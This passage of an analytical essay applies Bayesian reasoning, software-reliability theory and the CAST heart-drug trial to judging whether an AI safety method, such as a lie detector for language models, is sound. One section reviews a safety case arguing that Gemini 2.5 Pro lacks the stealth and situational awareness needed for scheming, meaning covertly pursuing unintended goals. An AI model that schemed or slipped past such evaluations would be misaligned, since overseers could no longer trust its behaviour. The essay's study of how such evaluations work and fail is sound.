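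In practice nobody knows either probability, and an assessor's doubts about A and B may be connected. If the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs, for instance, both channels could be wrong for the same reason. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C that some shared flaw defeats both channels, and treat failure as certain in that event. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

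If C is 1 in 100,000, A's probability of failure is 1 in 1,000 and B's probability of imperfection is 1 in 100, the result is about 2 in 100,000, half of which comes from C. Improving both channels until each probability was 1 in 10,000 would reduce their product to 1 in 100 million, but C would keep the total just above 1 in 100,000. A developer who backed up one lie detector with another trained on the same mislabelled data would face the same kind of limit.

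### Predictions that a record cannot support

After 50 correct verdicts and no errors, the hit-rate model with a uniform prior gives a probability of 0.34 that the next 100 verdicts will all be correct, and about 0.05 that the next 1,000 will be. An observer who is 90% sure that the method's rationale is correct can assign a probability of at least 0.9 in both cases, provided the verdicts fall within the rationale's scope.

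Soundness would also support predictions about cases unlike the tested ones. A failure rate is an average over some mix of demands, so it can change when the mix changes. A perfect method would not fail on any demand, so the mix would not matter. Researchers have no hit rate to rely on for models that deceive without having been told or trained to, but a true rationale that covered such models would still apply.

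But it takes evidence to show that a rationale covers the new cases, and even a proof may not be enough, because it shows only that a program meets its specification, which may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer managing the fuel was issuing correct commands to the pumps, but a fault in the computer kept them from getting through. A separate device correctly monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarms unless both fuel-management computers had failed.

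Littlewood and Rushby would accept this combination as evidence that a program is perfect: a formal specification that accurately captures the safety requirements, a proof that the program satisfies it, and tests without failures. They consider probabilities of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a simple, heavily checked channel. A lie detector has no such specification. The nearest equivalent to a proof is an experiment that varies the supposed cause and holds everything else fixed, like the rewording that exposed the wording detector. The National Research Council asked for something similar, a tested theory of the polygraph.

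A clean test record also supports soundness, though less than it may seem to. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that assuming independent tests can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Software with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests, for instance if the operating environment supplies a run of easy inputs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a growing run of successes can keep raising an assessor's confidence if the assessor thinks the system could be fault-free, since each success makes that more probable. An assessor who rules out that possibility from the start cannot rely on this effect.

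### How reviewers weighed a rationale for an AI system

Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model relies on a rationale of this kind. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to the case, a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth equal to that of the most capable humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances that it can use. Google DeepMind then argues from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.

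In April 2026, six outsiders published a review of this case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the evidence would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. A likelihood ratio expresses this comparison as a number, but the reviewers chose not to report any. They thought the probabilities would be highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to deployment. Instead, they used five verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

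The test results moderately support the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on these tasks and does not reliably show the kind of situational awareness the tasks measure. They only weakly support the claims the safety case depends on, that the model lacks the stealth and awareness that would matter in deployment.

The difference comes from the other reasons a model could fail the tests. The reviewers found a task about covering one's tracks fairly informative, because a very stealthy model should have done better on it. A task about long-term strategic rule-breaking was less informative, since a model could fail it through poor planning. The situational-awareness tests had a different weakness, because nine of the eleven were variations on one problem, in which the model must realize that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration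 file. Counting failures on all eleven as independent would be like counting many prompts from one template as independent.

The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither event involved stealth, but both were accidents, so they count more against the safety case's headline claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", than against its argument about scheming. The reviewers also point out that the headline claim is broader than the argument.

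The two reviewers who graded the evidence valued the exercise because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they did not find the grades directly useful. This is a modest result for a formal method of weighing evidence, though identifying the nine similar tasks was itself a substantial finding.

A second project, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026), proposes assessing understanding separately. The concern is that a polished safety case no longer proves that anybody understands it, especially if AI helped to write it. One document, the Understanding Basis, would explain why the available understanding is sufficient for the decision. It would cover whether the argument is coherent, what evidence supports it, which of its simplifications are "true enough", and how it fits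 with other sources. It would also check for "pathological coherence", where an argument is consistent only because it leaves out awkward facts.

In another document, the Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker would have to show that they understand the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. They would need to be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict how it would change under new conditions, challenge it and revise it. They could defer to experts on some parts, but only if they said so and gave reasons. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether the decision depends on it.

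Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They devised tests of understanding but have not yet given them to anyone, so it is unknown whether the tests work. Even good results would not establish that a safety method is sound, because people can thoroughly understand a false rationale. But people who understand a rationale might be more likely to notice which of its claims nobody has tested.

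### A plausible rationale that was wrong

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is medicine's standard warning against trusting a mechanism. People who have had a heart attack often develop extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who do are at greater risk of sudden death. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, so it seemed that these drugs would save lives.

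According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), the trial enrolled people who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. The investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). One of three drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and the investigators randomly assigned these patients to the active drug or a placebo.

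After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a matching placebo (3.0%). The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that a follow-up trial of the third drug, moricizine, also ended early, partly because too many patients died in their first two weeks on it.

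The investigators randomized only patients in whom the drugs had already suppressed extra beats, so the part of the rationale that failed was the assumption that suppression would prevent deaths. Before the trial, doctors knew that extra beats were associated with a higher risk of dying, but not whether suppressing them would lower that risk. A safety method can fail in the same way if it reliably changes an internal feature of a model that is correlated with the danger but doesn't cause it.

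The philosopher of medicine Jeremy Howick uses CAST to argue that statistical evidence is better than evidence about mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts Bennett Holman's reply that the case does not settle this question, because the drug industry's financial interests had severely biased the research. The earlier record also supports some caution about Howick's conclusion. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) notes that the companies already had data on more than 3,000 patients who had taken these two drugs, with no sign of such a serious effect. Some heart patients die whatever they take, so extra deaths are hard to detect without a comparison group. It took a randomized trial to show that the rationale was wrong. The earlier record had not shown this, and a larger collection of uncontrolled cases might not have either.

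After CAST, doctors avoided flecainide in many other kinds of structural heart disease, but *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* objects that the trial had tested only a narrow, high-risk group of heart attack survivors. Whether the result applies to other patients depends on why the drugs killed people, which the trial did not establish.

### Evidence for claims of perfection

Bertolino and Strigini accept that plausible arguments can mislead. They think perfectionists must support a claim of perfection with scientific evidence, usually statistical. An assessor could ask how many similar programs the same company has produced and how many turned out to be free of defects. If the claim rests on a formal proof, the assessor could ask how often similar proofs on similar problems have missed a defect.

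They think a probability of perfection above 90% is plausible only in favourable cases. For example, the program might do something very simple, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, in a few lines of thoroughly checked code. Or the claim might cover only one kind of failure, which a proof rules out. A probe can be as simple as a weighted sum of activations, but its rationale is about what those activations represent, and the network that produces them is far from simple.

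For a safety method, the corresponding statistic would be how often rationales of the same type have survived serious attempts to refute them. The assessor would first have to decide which rationales are comparable. Bertolino and Strigini complained in 1998 that nobody was collecting suitable statistics even for the kinds of software where perfection was plausible. In 2012, Littlewood and Rushby wrote that nobody yet had experience assessing probabilities of imperfection, so their example used a deliberately cautious 1 in 100.

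## How a single failure moves belief in a mixture model

A mixture model combines the two views of reliability. It assigns some probability to the method being sound and spreads the rest over the hit rates an unsound method might have. Each verdict then changes both the probability of soundness and the expected hit rate if the method is unsound. The survival equation for software has the same form.

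### Why a smooth prior rules out a perfect method

The beta curves of the hit-rate model cannot represent the belief that a method may always be right. Under a smooth curve, the probability that p lies in some range is the area under the curve over that range. A single point has no width, so the probability that p is exactly 1 is zero. Updating multiplies that probability by some factor, so it stays at zero, and even after 50 million correct verdicts the model implies that the method will eventually fail.

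In 1847, the mathematician Augustus De Morgan calculated that if 100 of 1,100 cases have been observed and all turned out the same way, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the remaining 1,000 all doing so (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023, *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*). He accepted the mathematics but thought the result conflicted with how people reason, because they seldom judge from the count alone. In his view, they also believe from wide experience that nature follows uniform laws, so even one instance of a new regularity can persuade them.

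In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad made the same point about finite populations. He assumed that, in a population of n members, every possible number of members with some property was equally likely beforehand. If all m members of a sample have the property, the probability that the whole population has it is then (m + 1)/(n + 1). A general rule therefore becomes highly probable only when someone has checked nearly every member. The statistician Harold Jeffreys later called this result preposterous, because it meant nobody could be reasonably sure that apple trees would always bear apples.

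### A lump of probability on the exact law

Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch proposed a remedy in a series of papers between 1919 and 1923. They gave the law itself a positive prior probability, however many cases it covers. Their 1921 paper also contains the odds form of Bayes' rule. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) traces the history of this work.

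The biologist J. B. S. Haldane published the first concrete version in 1932, using an example from plant genetics. When two genes lie on different chromosomes, 1/2 of the offspring should show a new combination of the parents' traits. When they lie on the same chromosome, the proportion is lower and could be anywhere between 0 and 1/2. The primrose *Primula sinensis* has twelve pairs of chromosomes, so two genes picked at random lie on different ones with probability about 11/12. Haldane therefore put 11/12 of the prior on exactly 1/2 and spread the other 1/12 evenly between 0 and 1/2.

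He then supposed that 160 of 400 seedlings show a new combination, where the exact law predicts about 200. This count is about 386 times as probable if the genes share a chromosome as it is if they lie on different ones. No single seedling contradicts the law, but the count lowers the odds that the genes lie on different chromosomes from 11 to about 0.03, and the probability from 92% to 2.8%.

Haldane's second case is closer to that of a method with a clean record. Let w be the prior probability that an exact law holds, and let every other frequency be equally likely if it does not. After n instances without an exception, the probability of the law is

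(n + 1)w / (nw + 1).

The law's probability approaches 1 as n grows, for any w above zero. If w is 0.01, the probability is 34% after 50 instances and 91% after 1,000.

In 1935 Jeffreys built significance tests on the same structure, putting half of the prior on an exact hypothesis and spreading the other half over the alternatives. He acknowledged in 1939 that Haldane had used the idea before him. Etz and Wagenmakers could not establish how much the two had discussed it while both were at Cambridge. Wagenmakers and colleagues find a version without numbers in the Greek physician Galen, who held that a medicine seen to work might work always, usually, half the time or rarely, and that only further observation could show which.

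For a safety method whose verdicts are always right if it is sound, the mixture prior is

prior for p = w × (a lump at p = 1) + (1 − w) × g(p)

where w is the prior probability of soundness and g is the curve for the hit rate of an unsound method. After a record of verdicts,

odds of soundness = w/(1 − w) × P(record | sound) / P(record | unsound).

For s correct verdicts and f wrong ones in a given order, the last term is the average of p^s × (1 − p)^f over the curve g.

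The record cannot determine w, the size of the lump. For this reason, Costa (2025) objects in *From Hume to Jaynes* that the size is arbitrary, so the mixture corrects the arithmetic of induction but doesn't justify induction itself. The objection is fair if the count is the only evidence. But there is often other evidence for a safety method's rationale, such as an experiment that varies the supposed cause, and that evidence can inform w. De Morgan gave a similar explanation of why people trust laws after few instances.

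### One error when a sound method never errs

Suppose g is flat, so that every hit rate is equally likely if the method is unsound. An unsound method then has a probability of 1/(n + 1) of giving n correct verdicts in a row, while a sound one always does, so the likelihood ratio is n + 1. For the hypothetical detector that followed wording, 50 successes multiply the odds of soundness by 51. If w is 0.5, the probability of soundness becomes 51/52, or 0.981.

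The rule of succession gave the same number for the probability that the 51st verdict would be correct, whereas here it is the probability that every future verdict will be correct. The chance that the next verdict is correct is even higher, because an unsound method would probably get it right too. The chance of an error on the next case is 1/(n + 2)², or 1 in 2,704 after 50 successes, compared with 1 in 52 under the rule of succession. (Haldane's formula for this chance contains a slip, which Wagenmakers and colleagues correct.) The models differ even more over long runs. The chance that the next 100 verdicts will all be correct is 0.987 in the mixture and 0.34 under the rule of succession.

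A real example of such a record comes from Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10^18. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that even if the conjecture were false, this record would make it very likely that any particular unchecked even number satisfies it. Similarly, 50 correct verdicts are a reason to expect a 51st whether or not the detector is sound.

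Successes gradually raise the odds that the method is sound, but a single error reduces them to zero, whether it comes after 50 successes or a million. A sound method in this model never errs, so the numerator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an error if the method is sound, is zero.

Costa discusses a more extreme proposal, which assigns a law full "confidence" until the first exception appears and none afterward. Costa objects that this is a rule for deciding when to act as if a law were true, not a measure of how strongly to believe it. A team could sensibly adopt such a rule for a detector, using it until it fails and then withdrawing it, but the rule would treat a detector with three successes the same as one with three thousand.

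A probability of zero is also permanent, since no later evidence can raise it. For this reason, Costa endorses Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving any empirical hypothesis a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The rule applies to probabilities assigned before seeing the evidence, but the strict model reaches 0 after one bad verdict. If the developers later find that somebody mislabelled the 51st statement, they have to remove that verdict and redo the calculation.

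Identifying soundness with a hit rate of 1 raises another problem. Wagenmakers and colleagues note that a long-run frequency p can equal 1 even when exceptions occur, as when a method makes several mistakes early on and none afterwards. An unsound method can also have a hit rate of 1 on the cases its developers use. The lump should represent the hypothesis that the rationale is true, together with whatever that hypothesis predicts about scored verdicts.

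### One error when a sound method can appear to err

Even a sound detector will sometimes appear to be wrong, because of a mislabelled statement, a corrupted file or a case outside its scope. Suppose this happens on 1 case in 1,000. The prior probability of soundness stays at 0.5, and the curve for an unsound detector stays flat. All the numbers in this calculation are illustrative.

The first 50 verdicts are correct. A sound detector produces such a record with a probability of 0.999^50, or 0.951, and an unsound one with a probability of 1/51, or 0.0196. The likelihood ratio is 0.951 / 0.0196 = 48.5. The prior odds were 1, so the odds of soundness are now 48.5 and its probability is

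48.5 / 49.5 = 0.98.

The 51st verdict is wrong, and nobody has yet looked into why. The probability of this was 0.001 if the detector is sound. If it is unsound, its expected hit rate after 50 successes was 51/52, so the probability of an error was 1/52, or 0.0192. The likelihood ratio is 0.001 / 0.0192 = 0.052. The odds fall to 48.5 × 0.052 = 2.52, and the probability of soundness to

2.52 / 3.52 = 0.72.

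So an unexplained failure leaves the detector more likely sound than not. A glitch in a sound detector is rare, at 1 case in 1,000, but after 50 successes an error from an unsound detector would also have been fairly surprising.

The developers then investigate and find that the reading depends on wording, which contradicts the rationale. Suppose that half of an unsound detector's failures would yield a diagnosis of this kind. For a sound detector the diagnosis would have to be mistaken, and suppose that this happens on only 1 case in 100,000, or 1 in 100 of its apparent failures. The probability of a failure with this diagnosis on the 51st case is then 0.00001 if the detector is sound and 0.5 × 0.0192 = 0.0096 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.00104. Applied to the odds after 50 successes, it gives 48.5 × 0.00104 = 0.050, and a probability of soundness of

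0.050 / 1.050 = 0.05.

This last ratio replaces the 0.052 for the unexplained failure and is the product of two factors. The failure itself divides the odds by about 19, and the diagnosis divides them by another 50. Because the odds started so high, the first factor lowers the probability of soundness only from 0.98 to 0.72. The second lowers it to 0.05.

An investigation can also raise the probability that the detector is sound. If the developers trace the error to a corrupted file, that kind of cause accounts for 99% of a sound detector's apparent failures but only half of an unsound one's. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98, and the probability rises from 0.72 to 0.83. In the hit-rate model, the two discoveries had the same effect.

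The strength of the diagnosis as evidence depends on how often investigators would blame the rationale when it is true. If they blamed it after 1 in 10 of a sound detector's apparent failures instead of 1 in 100, the probability of soundness would end at 0.34. If they blamed it half the time, the diagnosis would be equally common under both hypotheses and the probability would stay at 0.72. People who expect to find a flaw in a method and can choose among many possible explanations may well blame the rationale at a rate closer to half the time than to 1 in 10.

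### What the failure changes for prediction

To forecast the next verdict, the mixture model averages over its two hypotheses. After 50 successes, a sound detector is right on the next case with a probability of 0.999, and an unsound one with a probability of 51/52, or 0.981. Weighted by soundness, this gives

0.98 × 0.999 + 0.02 × 0.981 = 0.999.

After the diagnosed failure, the expected hit rate of an unsound detector is 51/53, or 0.962, and the forecast is

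0.05 × 0.999 + 0.95 × 0.962 = 0.96.

The failure lowers the probability of 100 further verdicts without an error from 0.338 to 0.116 for an unsound detector, but leaves it at 0.905 for a sound one.

| Evidence so far | Probability of soundness | Next verdict correct | Next 100 verdicts all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 correct verdicts | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.89 |
| Then one unexplained failure | 0.72 | 0.989 | 0.68 |
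| Then the diagnosis | 0.05 | 0.964 | 0.15 |

The developer who kept using the detector because it had been right 50 times in 51 was therefore making a reasonable forecast about the next case from the same source. The failure lowered the chance of a long run without an error much more than the chance of being right on the next case. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* sets up the same kind of forecast for software. Certifiers have some confidence that a program is free of faults, have seen it handle some demands, and want to know how likely it is to handle the rest.

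The diagnosed failure changes the forecast most for cases unlike the tested ones. Suppose the next statements come from a model that lies in the style of its honest statements. A sound detector whose scope includes these statements is still right 99.9% of the time. Suppose an unsound one is right only 10% of the time. After 50 successes, the expected accuracy on such a case is 0.98 × 0.999 + 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.98. The diagnosed failure lowers it to 0.14, a drop of more than 80 percentage points, compared with less than four for an ordinary verdict.

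### Changing the rival hypothesis

The flat curve usually overstates the support for soundness. It gives detectors that are right 10% of the time as much weight as those that are right 90% of the time, and 50 successes rule out most of these detectors. Developers would normally have discarded them long before a formal test. The more serious alternative to soundness is an unsound method that does well in the tested conditions.

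Suppose an unsound detector is right on exactly 98% of such cases. The probability of 50 successes is then 0.98^50, or 0.364, so the likelihood ratio is only 0.951 / 0.364 = 2.61 and the probability of soundness is 0.72. An unexplained failure has a probability of 0.001 if the detector is sound and 0.02 if it is not, so one such failure divides the odds of soundness by 20. The odds fall to 0.13 and the probability to 0.12. Under this assumption, it would take about 200 correct verdicts, rather than 50, to raise the probability of soundness to 0.98.

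An observer may be less certain than this of an unsound method's hit rate. Wagenmakers and colleagues describe a family of rivals in which g is a beta curve with b = 1 and a larger a, so that unsound methods tend to have high hit rates. If a sound method never errs, n successes multiply its odds by n/a + 1. With a = 49, an unsound method's average hit rate is 98%, and 50 successes about double the odds, whereas the flat curve would multiply them by 51. The table includes this curve, with sound methods again erring 1 time in 1,000.

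| Assumed hit rate of an unsound detector | Soundness after 50 successes | After an unexplained failure | After a diagnosed failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | almost 1 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| Any value, equally likely | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| Beta curve with a mean of 98% | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.004 |
| Exactly 98% | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.003 |
| Exactly 99.9% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The first row uses the coin-toss source of the Bovens-Hartmann model. If a sound detector can appear to err on 1 case in 1,000, even the diagnosed failure does not noticeably lower belief that the detector is sound, because a coin would produce 50 correct verdicts less than once in a million billion attempts. That conclusion is absurd, because the detector follows wording and so is neither sound nor a coin toss.

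The last row is the closest to that detector. Neither successes nor an unexplained failure can distinguish a sound method from an unsound one here, so the probability of soundness stays at its prior of 0.5 until somebody finds out why the failure happened. For a rival like this, the diagnosis is the only useful evidence, and a thousand further successes would not weaken it.

With the flat curve, a long record does weaken the effect of a failure. After 500 successes and one diagnosed failure, the probability of soundness is 0.75, because an unsound detector that has been right 500 times must have a very high hit rate, which makes failures of any kind improbable for it too. An unexplained failure after n successes has a likelihood ratio of 0.001 × (n + 2), which reaches 1 at 998 successes. Beyond that point, such a failure raises the probability of soundness, because a sound detector is assumed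 to show an apparent error in 1 case in 1,000, and an unsound detector with that record would be expected to fail even less often. An observer who gets this result should probably question the assumed error rate before treating the failure as evidence of soundness.

The result also depends on the assumed error rate and the prior. After an unexplained failure, the probability of soundness is 0.94 if a sound detector appears to err on 1 case in 100, and 0.21 if it appears to err on 1 in 10,000. After a diagnosed failure, these changes make little difference (0.03 and 0.05), provided that mistaken diagnoses remain as rare as 1 case in 100,000. The prior matters more in the diagnosed case. An observer who was 90% sure of the rationale at the start still gives it a probability of 0.31, while one who started at 10% gives it 0.006.

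All of these figures hold only if the verdicts are independent. If the 50 successes carried only as much information as 10 independent ones, the probability of soundness would have reached 0.92 instead of 0.98, and an unexplained failure would then have reduced it to 0.12.

Priors can have still stronger effects in assessments of software reliability. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* examines cautious assessors who cannot rule out pessimistic explanations of their test results. In some situations, once failures have occurred, such an assessor has no confidence that the software meets its reliability target, and no number of later successes changes this. The paper advises these assessors to look for stronger evidence of reliability before testing starts. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* describes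 a case in which any failure is extremely strong evidence that the software is close to completely unreliable. This result is far more pessimistic than 0.72, and it comes from the assumptions about faulty software.

### Mixed reports about one claim

In the detector calculation, each verdict concerns a different statement, and somebody knows the right answer. A source can also contradict itself about a single claim when nobody knows the truth. In that case, the Bovens-Hartmann model, in which a source is either perfect or random, gives two different results depending on how the observer processes the reports.

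Suppose an observer gives the claim a probability of 50% and the source a one-third chance of being reliable. The source reports that the claim is true, then false, then true. A perfect source could not have made all three reports, so the probability that the source is reliable falls to zero. The probability of the claim stays at 50%, because random reports carry no information about it.

An observer who processes the reports one at a time, and treats each result as a fresh starting point, never reaches zero:

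| After report | Probability of the claim | Probability that the source is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "true" | 67% | 33% |
| 2: "false" | 50% | 25% |
| 3: "true" | 62.5% | 25% |

After the first report, the beliefs about the source and the claim are linked, because if the source is reliable, the claim must be true. An observer who keeps only the two updated probabilities loses this link, and so treats the second report as surprising rather than as incompatible with a reliable source. The joint calculation is correct under the model's assumptions. Step-by-step updating is easier for people with limited memory, but its result can depend on the order of the reports.

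Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn compared the step-by-step version with Olsson's model, which treats reliability as a matter of degree. In each simulated run, an observer received 10 reports about one claim from a source with a fixed reliability. The simulations covered 441 combinations of source reliability and the base rate of true claims, with 1,000 runs for each. Observers began with moderate trust in the source and, in the first experiment, gave the claim a starting probability of 50%.

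The two models were almost equally accurate about the claim, and an observer who never revised their trust in the source did about as well. All three did badly when the source was usually wrong, even though Olsson's model can represent such a source. An observer who initially trusts a source and keeps hearing the same false report takes the consistency as a sign of reliability. When observers began with the true base rate, Olsson's model did noticeably better on sources that were usually wrong, but it still made large errors in many settings.

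The choice of model may still matter for the detector despite this near-tie. The simulations scored beliefs about the claim, but the developers want to know about the detector. The simulated observers also never learned any right answers, whereas the developers had 51. Step-by-step updating had already removed the most distinctive feature of the Bovens-Hartmann model, its refutation of a source that contradicts itself.

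An auditor without labels showing whether a statement was a lie can still find evidence against the rationale, but only by directly comparing the detector's readings of two wordings with the same content. If the readings disagree, one of them must be wrong. A sound detector with an independent error rate of 1 in 1,000 would give conflicting readings on only about 1 pair in 500, provided that both wordings fall within its scope.

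## Whether one well-understood failure is nearly decisive

In the mixture model, one diagnosed failure lowered the probability that the wording detector was sound from 0.98 to 0.05. The size of that drop came from assumed numbers, such as how often investigators blame a true rationale by mistake. The general argument that a single well-understood failure nearly refutes a method has four premises:

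1. A sound method would almost never fail in this way.
2. The diagnosis of the failure is right.
3. Soundness is all or nothing, so a method cannot lose just a little of it.
4. The cause is not peculiar to this one case.

### What the rationale rules out

A failure counts against a rationale only to the extent that it would be unlikely if the rationale were right. Some patients in the CAST trial would have died even if the heart drugs helped, so no single death could have refuted the case for the drugs. The evidence against them was the difference in death rates between patients who took them and patients who took a placebo.

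A vague rationale doesn't make any result improbable. Suppose developers claim only that their detector "responds to signs of dishonesty in most contexts". Whenever it misses a lie, they can reply that the context was unusual. But if a failure can't lower the probability of the rationale, a success can't raise it, because an observer's prior must equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is.

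Suppose a detector has a 0.5 probability of being sound. Its rationale allows an apparent error on 1 case in 1,000, whereas an unsound detector would err on 1 case in 50. A correct verdict then raises the probability of soundness to 0.505, and an error lowers it to 0.048. An error changes the probability far more because errors are much rarer than correct verdicts. If the rationale is so vague that it also allows an error on 1 case in 50, the probability stays at 0.5 after either result.

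A theory can also become vaguer after it fails. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) gives the example of Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. In Dorling's view, later Marxists stopped talking about living standards and turned to an undefined concept of "power". Developers would do something similar if they decided after a failure that their lie detector had really been measuring "internal tension".

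A precise rationale can even rule out a perfect record. If 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a sound detector should disagree with about 1 label in 20. It would have a 7.7% chance of matching all 50 labels in a test, and less than a 1 in 100 billion chance of matching all 500 in a longer one. A detector that did match all 500 would probably be responding to whatever misled the people who wrote the labels. Dorling makes a similar point about extrasensory perception. He would count a thousand correct playing-card guesses in a row as evidence against it, because even its defenders expect imperfect conditions to cause some errors, and cheating would explain a perfect score better.

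### Which assumption to blame

A rationale predicts a correct verdict only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, for instance that the code does what its developers intended and that the testers scored the case correctly. A wrong verdict shows that the rationale or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone does not identify which. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (Mayo, 1996) quotes Duhem on the error behind a failed prediction: "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us".

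In 1979 Dorling proposed a solution based on Bayes' rule, using a case from astronomy. Observations showed that the Moon was gradually speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained the effect, but John Couch Adams later found an oversight in the calculation, and the corrected prediction disagreed with the observations. The prediction also relied on the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences were too weak to matter.

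Dorling gave a prior of 0.9 to Newton's theory and 0.6 to the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction did not matter, and treated the two as independent. If both were true, the observed result could not occur. If tidal friction mattered, the result was equally likely whether or not Newton was right. If tidal friction did not matter and Newton was wrong, the result was only one-fiftieth as likely as when friction mattered, because nearly all the serious rivals to Newton's theory also failed to explain it.

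| Newton's theory | Tides too weak to matter | Prior | Relative probability of the result | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 1 | 0.897 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 1 | 0.100 |

Newton's theory falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while the auxiliary assumption falls from 0.6 to 0.003. This asymmetry comes mainly from the factor of one-fiftieth, although Dorling at first thought that the theory's higher prior played a large part. When he reversed the two priors in 1982, the theory still fell only from 0.6 to 0.56, while the auxiliary fell from 0.9 to 0.067. If Newton's rivals had explained the result as well as tidal friction did, his theory would have dropped from 0.9 to 0.78.

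The 0.78 also follows from a more general rule that the philosopher Michael Strevens proposed in 2001. He isolated what an observer learns from the bare fact that a theory T and an auxiliary H cannot both be true. If the two were independent beforehand, the new probability of the theory is

P(T | not both) = P(T) × (1 − P(H)) / (1 − P(T) × P(H)).

Under this rule, the less probable of the two loses more probability, and the theory loses more if the auxiliary was well established. If astronomers had been 99% sure that tides were too weak to matter, the probability of Newton's theory would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.08. The rule leaves out anything else in the result that favours one explanation over another, such as the failure of Newton's rivals to predict it.

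A lie detector's verdict can seem wrong because the detector's rationale is false, its code has an error or the case was scored wrongly. Suppose an auditor initially gives these faults probabilities of 20%, 5% and 1%, and ignores the chance that two occur together. A detector with a false rationale still gets most ordinary cases right, so it errs on a given case only 2% of the time. A coding error produces a wrong verdict 10% of the time, and a wrong label always makes a correct verdict look wrong. The developers then discover that rewording a statement flips the detector's reading. The probability of this discovery is 50% if the rationale is false, 2% if the cause was a coding error and 1% if it was a wrong label.

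| Explanation | Before the error | Knowing only that something is wrong | Allowing for how often each causes an error | After the rewording test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False rationale | 20% | 77% | 21% | 91% |
| Coding error | 5% | 19% | 26% | 4.5% |
| Wrongly scored case | 1% | 4% | 53% | 4.5% |

In the third column, Strevens's idea puts the blame on the explanation with the highest prior. The fourth column also uses the probability of an error under each explanation, which makes a wrong label the most likely cause. Only the rewording test makes a false rationale clearly the most likely cause.

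A coding error can explain away the failure, but it may also mean that the earlier successes no longer count as evidence. If a bug had made the detector read the wrong part of the network all along, the 50 correct verdicts would not support the rationale, because they came from a different procedure. Laplace's oversight similarly made an observation that conflicted with Newton's theory look like a triumph for it. A search that finds no bug does not prove there is none. Dorling suggests that even after a meticulous check of a long calculation, the odds that it contains no error may be only about 9 to 1.

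If the testers suspect wrong labels, they should recheck some of the detector's apparent successes as well as its apparent errors. Rechecking only the errors would inflate its record, as happened when polygraph examiners looked for excuses for their false alarms but didn't question their successes.

Mayo objects that Dorling's method can reconstruct a judgment about blame but cannot justify it, because someone who swapped the probabilities for the theory and the auxiliary would reach the opposite conclusion. She also thinks the evidence did not justify lowering the auxiliary's probability from 0.6 to 0.003. On her account, the Moon's motion showed only that nobody had ruled out tidal friction. To blame tidal friction for the anomaly, astronomers would have needed a severe test of that explanation, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false.

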